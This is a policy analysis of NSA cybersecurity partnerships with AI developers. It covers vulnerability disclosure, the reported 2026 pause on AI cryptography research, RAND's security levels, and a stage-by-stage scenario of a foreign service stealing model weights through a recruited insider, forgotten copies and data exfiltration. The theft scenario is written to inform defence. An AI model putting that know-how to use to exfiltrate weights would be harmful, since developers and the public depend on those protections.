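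Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing and for sharing threat intelligence. A developer that loses its contracts could still receive the NSA's warnings, but only if the head of an agency approved the exception and reported it to the White House. Companies therefore have some reason to worry that a dispute over how the government uses a model could affect the security help they get.

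How the NSA accesses a model also affects security. If it uses the model through the developer's own service, the weights stay where they are. If it runs the model on a classified network, another copy of the weights has to be guarded, although that network may well be harder to break into than the developer's. The developer would want the contract to specify who could access the copy and what would happen to it after the agency stopped using it.

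### The clearinghouse, the accord and the missing list of partners

The June order also called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by early July. AI models can now search software for flaws, so several companies may find the same flaw and each report it to the program's overworked maintainers. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the searches, confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. The Treasury Department leads the effort and consults the NSA, among other agencies.

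Developers would join the clearinghouse mainly to protect other people's software, not their own weights. Ropes & Gray thought the clearinghouse could give members valuable information about flaws, but warned that opposing lawyers might later subpoena what members shared. There appears to be no public account of whether it is working or who belongs to it.

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

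The accord might improve security indirectly, because an auditor who examines how a company controls its models may also notice who can copy them. But it mainly concerns what the models do, including hacking that nobody intended, and Mascellino mentions no role for the NSA. A company's signature is not evidence that it has joined the agency's partnerships or its testing program.

The NSA has kept its AI partners' names private since Walter's interview in 2024. Kosiba named none in August 2026, and coverage of the December statement identifies none. Anthropic is the only developer whose models the NSA is reported to use, and that report came from a newspaper's sources. No developer has been publicly confirmed to have received the help in section 4(c) or submitted a model under the June order.

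## What conflicts arise because the NSA also spies and breaks codes?

When the NSA finds a way into a popular operating system, its defenders and its spies can want opposite things. The defenders would like the manufacturer to fix the flaw because American companies and soldiers use the system, but the spies may want to keep the manufacturer from learning of it because foreign ministries use the system too. A patch normally goes to every customer, so the agency can't protect one group and keep its access to the other.

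Encryption raises the same problem. The NSA recommends codes to the US government and tries to break the ones foreign governments use, and these are now often the same codes. AI developers faced this conflict in 2026, when their models began to find weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet.

### Three cases that companies remember

Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody can guess. In 2006 NIST approved four ways of generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had designed. It relied on fixed values whose origin nobody had explained. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose those values could have kept a secret key for predicting the generator's output, but they did not show that the NSA had one.

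Evidence of intent came six years later, in September 2013, when The New York Times reported from Edward Snowden's documents that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had become the sole editor of this one. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a popular toolkit. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product. NIST withdrew the generator. The case for a deliberate back door is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published the master key. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop its support after 2007 was "regrettable", but he didn't admit to a back door.

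The Juniper Networks case was worse for American security. Juniper, whose firewalls protected US government offices, found unauthorized code in its products in December 2015. Outside researchers worked out that Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own fixed values, and that an intruder had replaced them. If the NSA did build a back door into the algorithm, the intruder had altered it and used it. Bloomberg later attributed the break-in to Chinese hackers.

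In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and Britain's GCHQ had tapped the private cables linking Google's and Yahoo's data centers abroad. The evidence, again from Snowden, included a hand-drawn sketch of where Google removed its encryption, marked with a smiley face, and an internal count of more than 181 million records sent to NSA headquarters in the 30 days ending January 9, 2013. General Alexander denied that the agency had access to the companies' servers, which the Post had not alleged.

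This is the most awkward case for the forums, because Google had been helping the Enduring Security Framework in the year before that count. No public evidence suggests that the NSA used anything it learned in the forum to tap the cables. But Google's engineers were helping the agency while its collectors were tapping the company's cables, and Google responded by encrypting the links.

In the third case, the NSA kept a Windows flaw secret. Former employees told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used a tool to exploit it, code-named EternalBlue, for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. On May 12 hackers used it to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files for ransom, to more than 200,000 computers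 in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. The attack disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, and officials estimated that hospitals had canceled 19,000 appointments.

The NSA has never publicly confirmed that the tool was its own, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it was within days of the attack. Many of the victims could have avoided the attack by installing the patch, but they would have had five more years to install it if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

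### How the government decides which flaws to disclose

Officials weigh such cases in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which has existed in some form since 2010. The White House first described it in detail in 2014, after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw, a claim the agency denied. The White House published the full charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry.

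Under that charter, an agency that finds or acquires an unknown flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they disagree about disclosure, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary. Its members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much intelligence it could produce. A flaw that the board withholds comes up for review every year.

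The board includes the Treasury and Commerce departments, so intelligence agencies don't decide alone. But the charter makes a large exception for agreements with companies and foreign partners that restrict what the government can disclose. Such an agreement could keep a purchased hacking tool out of the process.

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it didn't say how soon. By that measure, EternalBlue could count as a disclosure even though the agency used it for five years first. A later government report said agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten they had originally decided to keep secret, but it didn't say how many they were still keeping secret.

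Keeping a flaw secret is safer if nobody else is likely to find it, and researchers disagree about how often others do. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 flaws from a private collection and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of them in a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of flaws, mainly in browsers and phones, and estimated 15% to 20%. If the yearly rate stays steady, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within five years is 25% at the RAND rate and 56% at 15%. Both studies predate AI models that can search software for flaws, so others are probably more likely to find them now.

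### Does a good defender need to attack?

The NSA's defenders argue that people who break into systems know best how to protect them, and they are partly right. The agency's warning about the BIOS came out of research into destroying computers, and its analysts can see which flaws foreign hackers are preparing to use.

The NSA has also strengthened encryption. Its best example is the advice it gave IBM in the 1970s on a code that became the national standard. Around 1990 academics discovered a way of attacking such codes and found that IBM's design resisted it unusually well. IBM and the NSA had known about the method all along. But according to a 1978 Senate committee report, the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a shorter key would do, which made the code easier to break by trying every possible key.

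The NSA's later disclosures to Microsoft are better evidence of a change. In January 2020 it reported a Windows 10 flaw that could have helped a spy disguise malicious software as a trusted product, and for the first time it let Microsoft publicly credit the agency. The Exchange flaws it reported the next year would also have been valuable to its own hackers. These cases show that the NSA sometimes puts defense ahead of spying, though they don't reveal which flaws it kept secret.

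The argument supports close contact between attackers and defenders more strongly than it supports putting one director in charge of both. France's national cybersecurity agency reports through the prime minister's office and is separate from the foreign intelligence service. Google's Project Zero finds serious flaws in other companies' products without spying on anyone.

### Splitting the agency, and merging it again

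After the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed a five-member review group that included Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. In *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), the group recommended that the NSA do only foreign intelligence and that its defensive branch, the Information Assurance Directorate, become a separate agency within the Pentagon. The group worried that staff who had found a way into a system might not want it patched. It also advised the government not to undermine encryption standards, and to keep security flaws secret only rarely and briefly.

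Obama did not split up the NSA, and in February 2016 its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, announced that its defensive branch would merge with its spying branch into a single operations directorate. The merger was meant to help the two sides work together, but it left companies without an obvious defensive office to deal with.

The Cybersecurity Directorate, created in 2019, partly reversed this by giving the defenders their own leader and a public face. The forums have grown since then, which suggests that companies found the directorate easier to work with. But its head still answered to the same director as the spies. The 2026 reorganization keeps a separate cybersecurity center and the same reporting line.

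Britain has a similar arrangement with a clearer role for the defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ but has its own chief executive and deals openly with the public. In 2018 GCHQ published its process for deciding what to do with flaws, which defaults to disclosing them. A senior official, usually from the centre, chairs the board that settles disputed cases, and the centre's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees the process. In the United States, the White House runs the equivalent board and the NSA handles the paperwork.

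Neither structure removes the conflict, since GCHQ also took part in tapping Google's cables. But the British one gives the people responsible for defense a formal role in the decision, which might reassure a company about to report a flaw more than a promise would.

### The cryptography dispute, from summer to November 2026

By 2026 the NSA was no longer the only American organization that might find a serious weakness in widely used encryption. Citing unnamed sources, VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing the subject with the government since the summer. The companies reportedly told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics involved.

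The companies later confirmed the most important part in a joint statement of December 5, published by Anthropic (2026). They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They also said they had "promptly" reported these weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

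According to VandeHei's sources, the NSA was alarmed, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. The fear is reasonable, since foreign spies are targeting these companies. It would justify limiting access to the results, but it doesn't necessarily justify stopping the research.

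OpenAI may have had its own reasons to stop, with or without a call from the NSA. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a report by The Information about Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. According to that report, Chen told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

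On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on a different subject, the mathematics behind two standards for quantum-resistant (or post-quantum) encryption. Anthropic had found no practical way to break the standards, but it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. If the company had already paused its cryptography research, as Reuters later reported, it evidently still published this work.

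### A week of warnings

On December 2 the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency mentioned in its announcement, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that AI companies had reported "recent discoveries" affecting some systems now in use. Sabin (2026), *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, also traced the call to those private reports.

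The NSA advised organizations to list everywhere they use the older kind of encryption, update the systems that issue digital certificates, and decide what to do about equipment that nobody can patch. It also advised them to move their web connections to the current version of the standard security protocol. New purchases for national security systems already had to use quantum-resistant codes from January 1, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, and an executive order earlier in the year had moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030.

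The tone of the announcements varied. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, the NSA said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", but its own release called the threat "significant". Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organizations with sensitive data to speed up but advised most users to take "a measured approach". British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, though they may have learned of it from the Americans.

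Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he couldn't give all the details. Late that night, eight large technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, issued a statement supporting a rapid move to the new standards. The ESF would probably have handled the matter this way, with a briefing for selected companies followed by coordinated public support.

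Everyone else had to guess. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda tried to work out from the NSA's wording which codes were at risk, and concluded that people should move to the new ones much faster than planned. Otto suggested that Anthropic's papers of November 30 had prompted the advisory, but the companies later said the weaknesses were unrelated to those papers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets and that bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

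The joint statement of December 5 was partly an attempt to reassure people. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. The White House circulated the statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called the cooperation "essential" to national security.

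The companies didn't mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were making their models less able to help anyone develop new attacks on common codes. They also defended the research, arguing that trying to break a code is a standard way to test it. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They probably included that argument because someone had asked them to slow down.

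### The reported pauses and proposed rules

The New York Times reported on December 3, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Three days later, Reuters reported that the NSA had asked Google too (the story ran in Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, but VandeHei thought it was unclear whether all of them had.

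| Company | Reported pause | Basis | Company's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since October | One unnamed source for the date | Joint statement with no mention of a pause |
| OpenAI | Since about mid-November | Press reports of Chen's instruction; unnamed sources on the NSA's role | Referred Reuters to the joint statement |
| Google | Since November | Two unnamed sources | No response to Reuters |

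The NSA probably asked for some kind of pause, since three news organizations published separate accounts of the request. But the accounts may share sources, and some of those sources may work for companies that oppose restrictions.

The rules that the NSA was reportedly considering go further. According to the same two sources, they would do three things:

- require people in the AI industry to hold US government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work
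- limit how far commercial customers could use AI to find weaknesses in codes
- give the NSA a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking

The sources said the NSA had shared its proposals with the companies. Reuters couldn't determine whether the agency intended them as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them. The companies have publicly confirmed restrictions on customers, but nobody has publicly confirmed the clearances or the first look.

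OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to determine who sees such work and when. He didn't confirm a particular rule, but he seems to have been describing a decision the government had already made.

Many others objected. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) found that both large companies and independent experts argued that controls would harm national security. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back almost two months, and that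 some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese researchers kept working during the pause, it used up about two-thirds of that lead in one field.

The NSA replied on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was "simultaneously advancing research that improves national security", according to Lotz. But DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. An agency could hold up research in one sensitive field and still believe that it wasn't slowing technology in general. Research that improves national security could mean better codes or better ways of breaking them.

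### Coordination or regulation?

Much of the public record looks like responsible coordination. The companies found the weaknesses and chose to report them, and the government then warned the public. VandeHei said the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected, and he called the episode "smart, proactive thinking". He also argued that no other federal agency could handle an encryption crisis. That is a slight overstatement, since NIST's cryptographers ran the public competition that produced most of the post-quantum standards, but NIST can't tell a company what Chinese code-breakers are working on.

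Security researchers routinely keep a flaw quiet while someone fixes it, but they usually report it to the maker and decide when to publish. Project Zero normally gives a maker 90 days. In the cryptography case, the companies reported to an agency that also breaks codes, and they consulted the government about what to tell the public.

The NSA could warn Americans about the weakness and still exploit it abroad, so even the public warning doesn't settle whether the agency's defenders prevailed. A software patch can close a hole within days, but replacing the world's encryption takes years. In the meantime, the messages of foreign governments that are slow to change may remain readable, and anyone who has stored their old messages can try to decrypt them later. No public evidence shows that the NSA is exploiting the weakness in this way.

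On the other hand, keeping the weaknesses secret would have been risky, because two companies had found weaknesses separately and a third, perhaps in China, could probably do the same. Knowing when the NSA first learned of them would help outsiders judge how long it waited before warning the public, but the companies have said they won't publish exact timelines. No one has said whether the weaknesses went through the government's process for deciding whether to disclose them.

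Secret regulation is a more worrying possibility, though the evidence for it is weaker. VandeHei didn't name any of the models the administration had reportedly blocked or explain what power it had used. The executive order of June 2 ruled out mandatory licensing under the formal testing process. If officials are blocking models anyway, they are relying either on some other authority or on the companies' reluctance to say no.

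The proposed clearances also raise the question of whether a company's own research could become secret. President Obama's 2009 classification rules let the government classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A private company's mathematical discovery wouldn't normally qualify, but the company could agree to give the government control of it, for example in a research contract. An agreement that a company calls voluntary could therefore bring its own work under government secrecy. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers already feared losing access to their own research in this way.

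The NSA has tried something like a voluntary first look before. In the late 1970s it worried about the new academic interest in cryptography, and in 1981 a study group that included university representatives recommended that researchers send their papers to the agency before publishing them. Researchers could decline to send them or ignore the agency's comments. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, thought even this went too far and dissented. The arrangement gradually faded, and academic cryptography flourished. In the 1990s the government tried mandatory controls on the export of strong encryption, but largely abandoned them as similar products spread abroad.

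Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so the 2026 proposals would affect far fewer people than either of those efforts and would be easier to enforce quietly. Clearances and a compulsory first look would be regulation whatever the NSA called them, and companies could at least challenge a published rule in court. A first look would also worsen the conflict between the agency's missions, since its code-breakers could learn of a weakness before the people who maintain the code. Sending each finding to NIST and CISA at the same time, with a deadline for warning the public, would reduce that risk.

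The pauses are harder to classify. Altman's approval suggests that OpenAI didn't feel coerced, and no company has publicly complained. But the joint statement's defense of continued research suggests that the companies and the NSA disagree about how long the pauses should last. No company is known to have refused a pause, so outsiders can't tell what the consequences would have been.

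## Do NSA partnerships suit AI developers facing state espionage?

Through a partnership, the NSA could warn an AI developer that a foreign intelligence service is targeting it and show how that service might break in. But preventing a thief from copying a model depends mostly on the company's own engineering, and the FBI is better placed to deal with an employee recruited by a foreign service.

### What do foreign services want from AI developers?

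In its December statement, the NSA said foreign intelligence services were targeting AI companies' "models, research, and people", as Lotz reported. The public evidence is much better for some kinds of theft than for others, and is probably best for model outputs, because the September advisory on distillation named Chinese companies and described their methods.

Theft of AI research has led to a criminal conviction. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a former Google engineer stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including custom hardware designs and software for training advanced models. He didn't need to hack anything. Prosecutors said he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, and that a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he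 was in China.

Hackers have also targeted research. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied employees' discussions of the company's technology. The New York Times reported the next year that OpenAI had not told the FBI, because its executives thought the hacker was a private individual. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* cites breaches at OpenAI alongside FBI warnings that China and other states are targeting American AI companies.

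Foreign operatives also try to become employees. North Koreans have used stolen identities and AI-generated photos to get remote IT jobs at American companies. In December 2026, Nextgov reported that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get hired. Many of them probably want the salary, but a job also gives them access to company systems.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing a frontier developer's weights. RAND (2024) counted one leak, or arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, but neither seems to have been the work of spies. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

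### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based partly on interviews with about 30 experts. Each level corresponds to the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Second-factor logins, basic training |
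| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and malicious employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
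| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND meant the defenses as a starting point, not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the last two. Some thought the SL3 defenses would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

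The gap between SL3 and SL4 matters most for developers worried about state espionage, because RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers could each run an SL4-sized operation more than 100 times a year. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. Some have surely improved since. But when Anthropic adopted stricter security in May 2025, its policy still did not aim to protect against state programs that specifically targeted the company, for example by compromising an insider.

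Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and need active government support. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. Their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written with input from AI companies and government specialists, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. To meet that date, developers would have to start now on the parts that take years, such as secure buildings and new chip features.

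In 2026 RAND extended the levels to research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that such secrets are harder to contain than weights because they exist in documents, chats and people's heads. They are also very valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Experts at RAND's workshop consistently named human spying as the top threat.

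### A theft, stage by stage

Suppose a developer's newest model fills two terabytes, and a foreign service assigns 100 people and $10 million to stealing it.

A foreign intelligence service might begin with an engineer who works on an AI developer's training cluster. A man posing as an investor meets her at a conference, pays her for harmless market advice, and then asks for more sensitive information. A warning would help most at this point. If the NSA has intercepted messages about her, it can tell the FBI, which can investigate. The NSA's AI center could also brief companies on how such recruiters work, as Gekker and colleagues suggest, without revealing anything classified.

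Vetting at hiring might catch a false identity, but it is less useful against an employee who turns against the company later. The Google engineer had been at the company for about three years when, according to prosecutors, a Chinese start-up offered him a senior job. Repeated checks would have had a better chance of catching him. Managers can learn the warning signs from a guidance paper, and a joint test could use a fake investor to see how many employees report the approach. A DNS filter can't stop a supposed investor from recruiting an employee in person. Only the company can arrange its systems so that a spy would need to recruit more than one engineer to steal its secrets.

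Next, the engineer opens a file that gives the service control of her laptop. The NSA's ordinary services are strongest at this stage. If the malware contacts a domain the agency knows is malicious, the filter may block the connection. A penetration test could show how far an intruder could get from her account. The existing guidance recommends two-factor authentication and separate computers for sensitive work.

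If she logs in herself at her usual hour, all of this may fail to detect it. The company then has to rely on narrow permissions, a second person's approval for sensitive actions, and software that spots unusual behavior. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover malicious insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

The intruders now read internal documents to find out where the weights are. They also look for forgotten copies, perhaps on a server that someone set up for an experiment. The NSA can't see them doing this, though it might intercept their reports home. Its 2024 paper on deploying AI recommends keeping weights in a separate part of the network, but a company can't move copies it has forgotten. In a joint test, government testers might find those copies by searching for the weights as a foreign service would, and the company could delete or lock down whatever they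 found.

The company also has to decide who can read the weights. Some of RAND's experts said the number of people with access should be in the low tens, while others thought such a small number unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers run experiments without reading the weights directly would make the decision easier.

Finally, the service copies the weights out. Copying two terabytes at one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. A warning would probably come too late, and the DNS filter wouldn't detect a transfer to a numerical IP address.

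A physical limit on outgoing data would work better. A group of servers that writes 10,000 tokens a second for customers needs to send out only about 40 kilobytes a second. If the hardware capped output at that rate, copying the model through one group would take about 19 months. A thief who controlled 100 such groups could copy a different piece from each and finish in under six days, so a company with many servers would also need alarms and people ready to respond. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about whether these limits work and how much they would disrupt legitimate use.

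The draft SL5 standard combines such limits with isolated enclaves for the weights. Transfers above the limit would have to go on encrypted drives. The draft also borrows from the NSA, including the agency's rule that long-distance links should use two encryption devices from different suppliers. The agency's technical advice is useful here, but the company has to buy the equipment and put up with the inconvenience.

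After a theft of model weights, the NSA might be the only organization that could discover the model running in a foreign data center. The company would then learn of the theft, though it wouldn't get the weights back.

Stealing a research secret can be much simpler, because the engineer could explain a new training method to the investor over dinner without touching the network.

### How strong is the case for partnership?

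AI developers asked for this kind of help before the NSA made its current offer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that the government should set up classified and unclassified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, and speed up security clearances for industry staff. The same month, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, linked to relief from state AI laws.

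The best argument for these partnerships is that the NSA has intelligence nobody else can supply. The one independent study of a similar program found that the NSA's data added little to what companies already had. A leading AI developer with a good security team might also already have most of the threat indicators the NSA shares. But no security vendor sells intercepted messages about which engineer a foreign intelligence service plans to approach. One warning like that could justify the partnership, although the NSA can't promise it will ever have one.

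The agency's experience as an attacker is also valuable, but companies can hire some of it. Rob Joyce, the NSA's former cybersecurity director, is among the people thanked in the draft SL5 standard. Private firms also sell tests by skilled attackers. *AI Security Priorities*, which has three authors from one such firm, Irregular, discloses that the firm could profit if developers followed the paper's recommendations. Still, a private tester can't use the NSA's current tools or its latest intelligence on foreign hackers.

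The third advantage is low cost, but the NSA's free services are inexpensive partly because they leave out the expensive work, such as isolated networks and secure buildings. Gekker and colleagues argue that companies will underinvest in SL5 because much of the benefit goes to the public. They suggest that the government share the cost, which it doesn't do by offering threat briefings.

### How strong are the objections?

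Many of the people who build AI models can't easily get a US security clearance, which generally requires citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that among top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become US citizens, but a company that shared threat information only with cleared staff would leave out many of its researchers. Gekker and colleagues, who favor more vetting, acknowledge that overly restrictive rules could slow research and put off talented people.

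This objection is strongest against using clearances to decide who may do research, as the NSA proposed for cryptography, according to The Straits Times. It is weaker against threat sharing, because the CCC mostly shares unclassified information. A small cleared team could receive the rest and tell colleagues what to do without explaining why. Instead of government clearance, the draft SL5 standard proposes private vetting that depends on access, though its authors aren't sure this would be enough against a state.

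Foreign customers may worry that the NSA will see their data. After the Snowden leaks in 2013, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. The American cloud industry kept growing, but an AI developer may hold customers' source code, contracts and medical questions, so the worry is reasonable. A promise not to share customers' prompts with the NSA would help, especially if an outside auditor checked it.

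Small developers may never get an invitation, since the NSA picks its AI partners for their importance to national security. This makes some sense, because foreign intelligence services will want the best models most. However, hackers could get into a large developer through a small company that supplies it with software or contractors, so the NSA's advice should also reach companies it hasn't invited.

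The forums' secrecy is harder to defend. The NSA needs some secrecy to protect its intercepts, but it could publish, without naming any company, how many AI developers it helps and how often its warnings were new to them. It hasn't published these figures, and no outside evaluation provides them.

Intelligence agencies also get hacked. In November 2026, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed a breach of an unclassified system for open-source intelligence, according to *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026). *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a source who said the problem had been resolved and had not affected classified systems. *CIA, ODNI Hit By Cyberattack Targeting Open-Source Intelligence System* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that the breach followed a reported hack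 of an FBI crime database and disruptions on the NSA's internal network, though the disruptions may not have been hacks.

The CIA breach is a fair warning about what to share with the CCC, because much of the center's exchange with companies also takes place on unclassified systems, though the breach doesn't show that the NSA would lose a developer's secrets. A list of addresses to block would do little damage if it leaked. A full report on how to reach a company's weights could do a great deal, so the company should keep that report on its own machines and let government testers read it there. CSIS makes a similar point about AI companies' work with national laboratories, where each new partner gives hackers another possible way in.

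### What happened when Anthropic said no?

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose and rejected further limits. It then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full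 court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

The NSA, part of the Pentagon, was still using Anthropic's models in August under what DiMolfetta called "carveouts." There is no public account of whether that use continued after the September ruling, but Anthropic was still consulting the government about cryptography that fall.

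A developer can refuse the government something important and keep working with the NSA, at least if it makes a model the agency badly wants. A smaller company with an ordinary model would have less bargaining power. It might also lose its Pentagon contracts, which are the usual way to qualify for the CCC's free services.

The dispute was about how the military could use a product, not whether the company would accept help with its defenses, so it doesn't show that the government would punish a developer for declining the CCC's services. But the same department buys from developers and helps protect them, and a dispute over one role can affect the other.

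The June memorandum broadened this risk, because a company that repeatedly violates the memorandum's policies can lose its national security contracts. According to Fudan University, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis directly linked the memorandum's rule against vendors disabling models to the Anthropic dispute.

The court's reasoning also creates a problem for security. A developer that can change or switch off a model can use that power against a customer, but also to fix a flaw or stop a hijacked copy. If the government wants to limit that power, the contract should still allow emergency fixes.

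### What could other bodies add?

The Commerce Department's testing center has the most publicly known experience with frontier models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed.

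There is also some evidence that developers act on the center's findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that both companies published security improvements that followed from the center's work with the British government's AI Security Institute. The center has no spying mission, which may reassure foreign customers. But it mainly tests models rather than the security around them, and its budget is small for the work it already has.

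The FBI is the right agency for the first stage of the theft, because it can investigate and arrest the fake investor. A developer should know whom to call there before it suspects anyone. But an investigation may take months and can end in a public trial, so some companies may hesitate to report an embarrassing break-in. The NSA and FBI would do best together, since the NSA may overhear the recruiter abroad and the FBI can follow him in the United States.

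An industry-run sharing body could include small developers and foreign staff from the start. It could circulate reports of break-ins and near misses without making every company deal with an intelligence agency. Industries such as finance and energy already have these bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, does some of this, but Gekker and colleagues see gaps in its membership and in day-to-day security sharing. A full body would need money, rules for rivals who exchange information, and very good security, because its files would show hackers where many companies are weak. Unlike the NSA, it also couldn't intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages.

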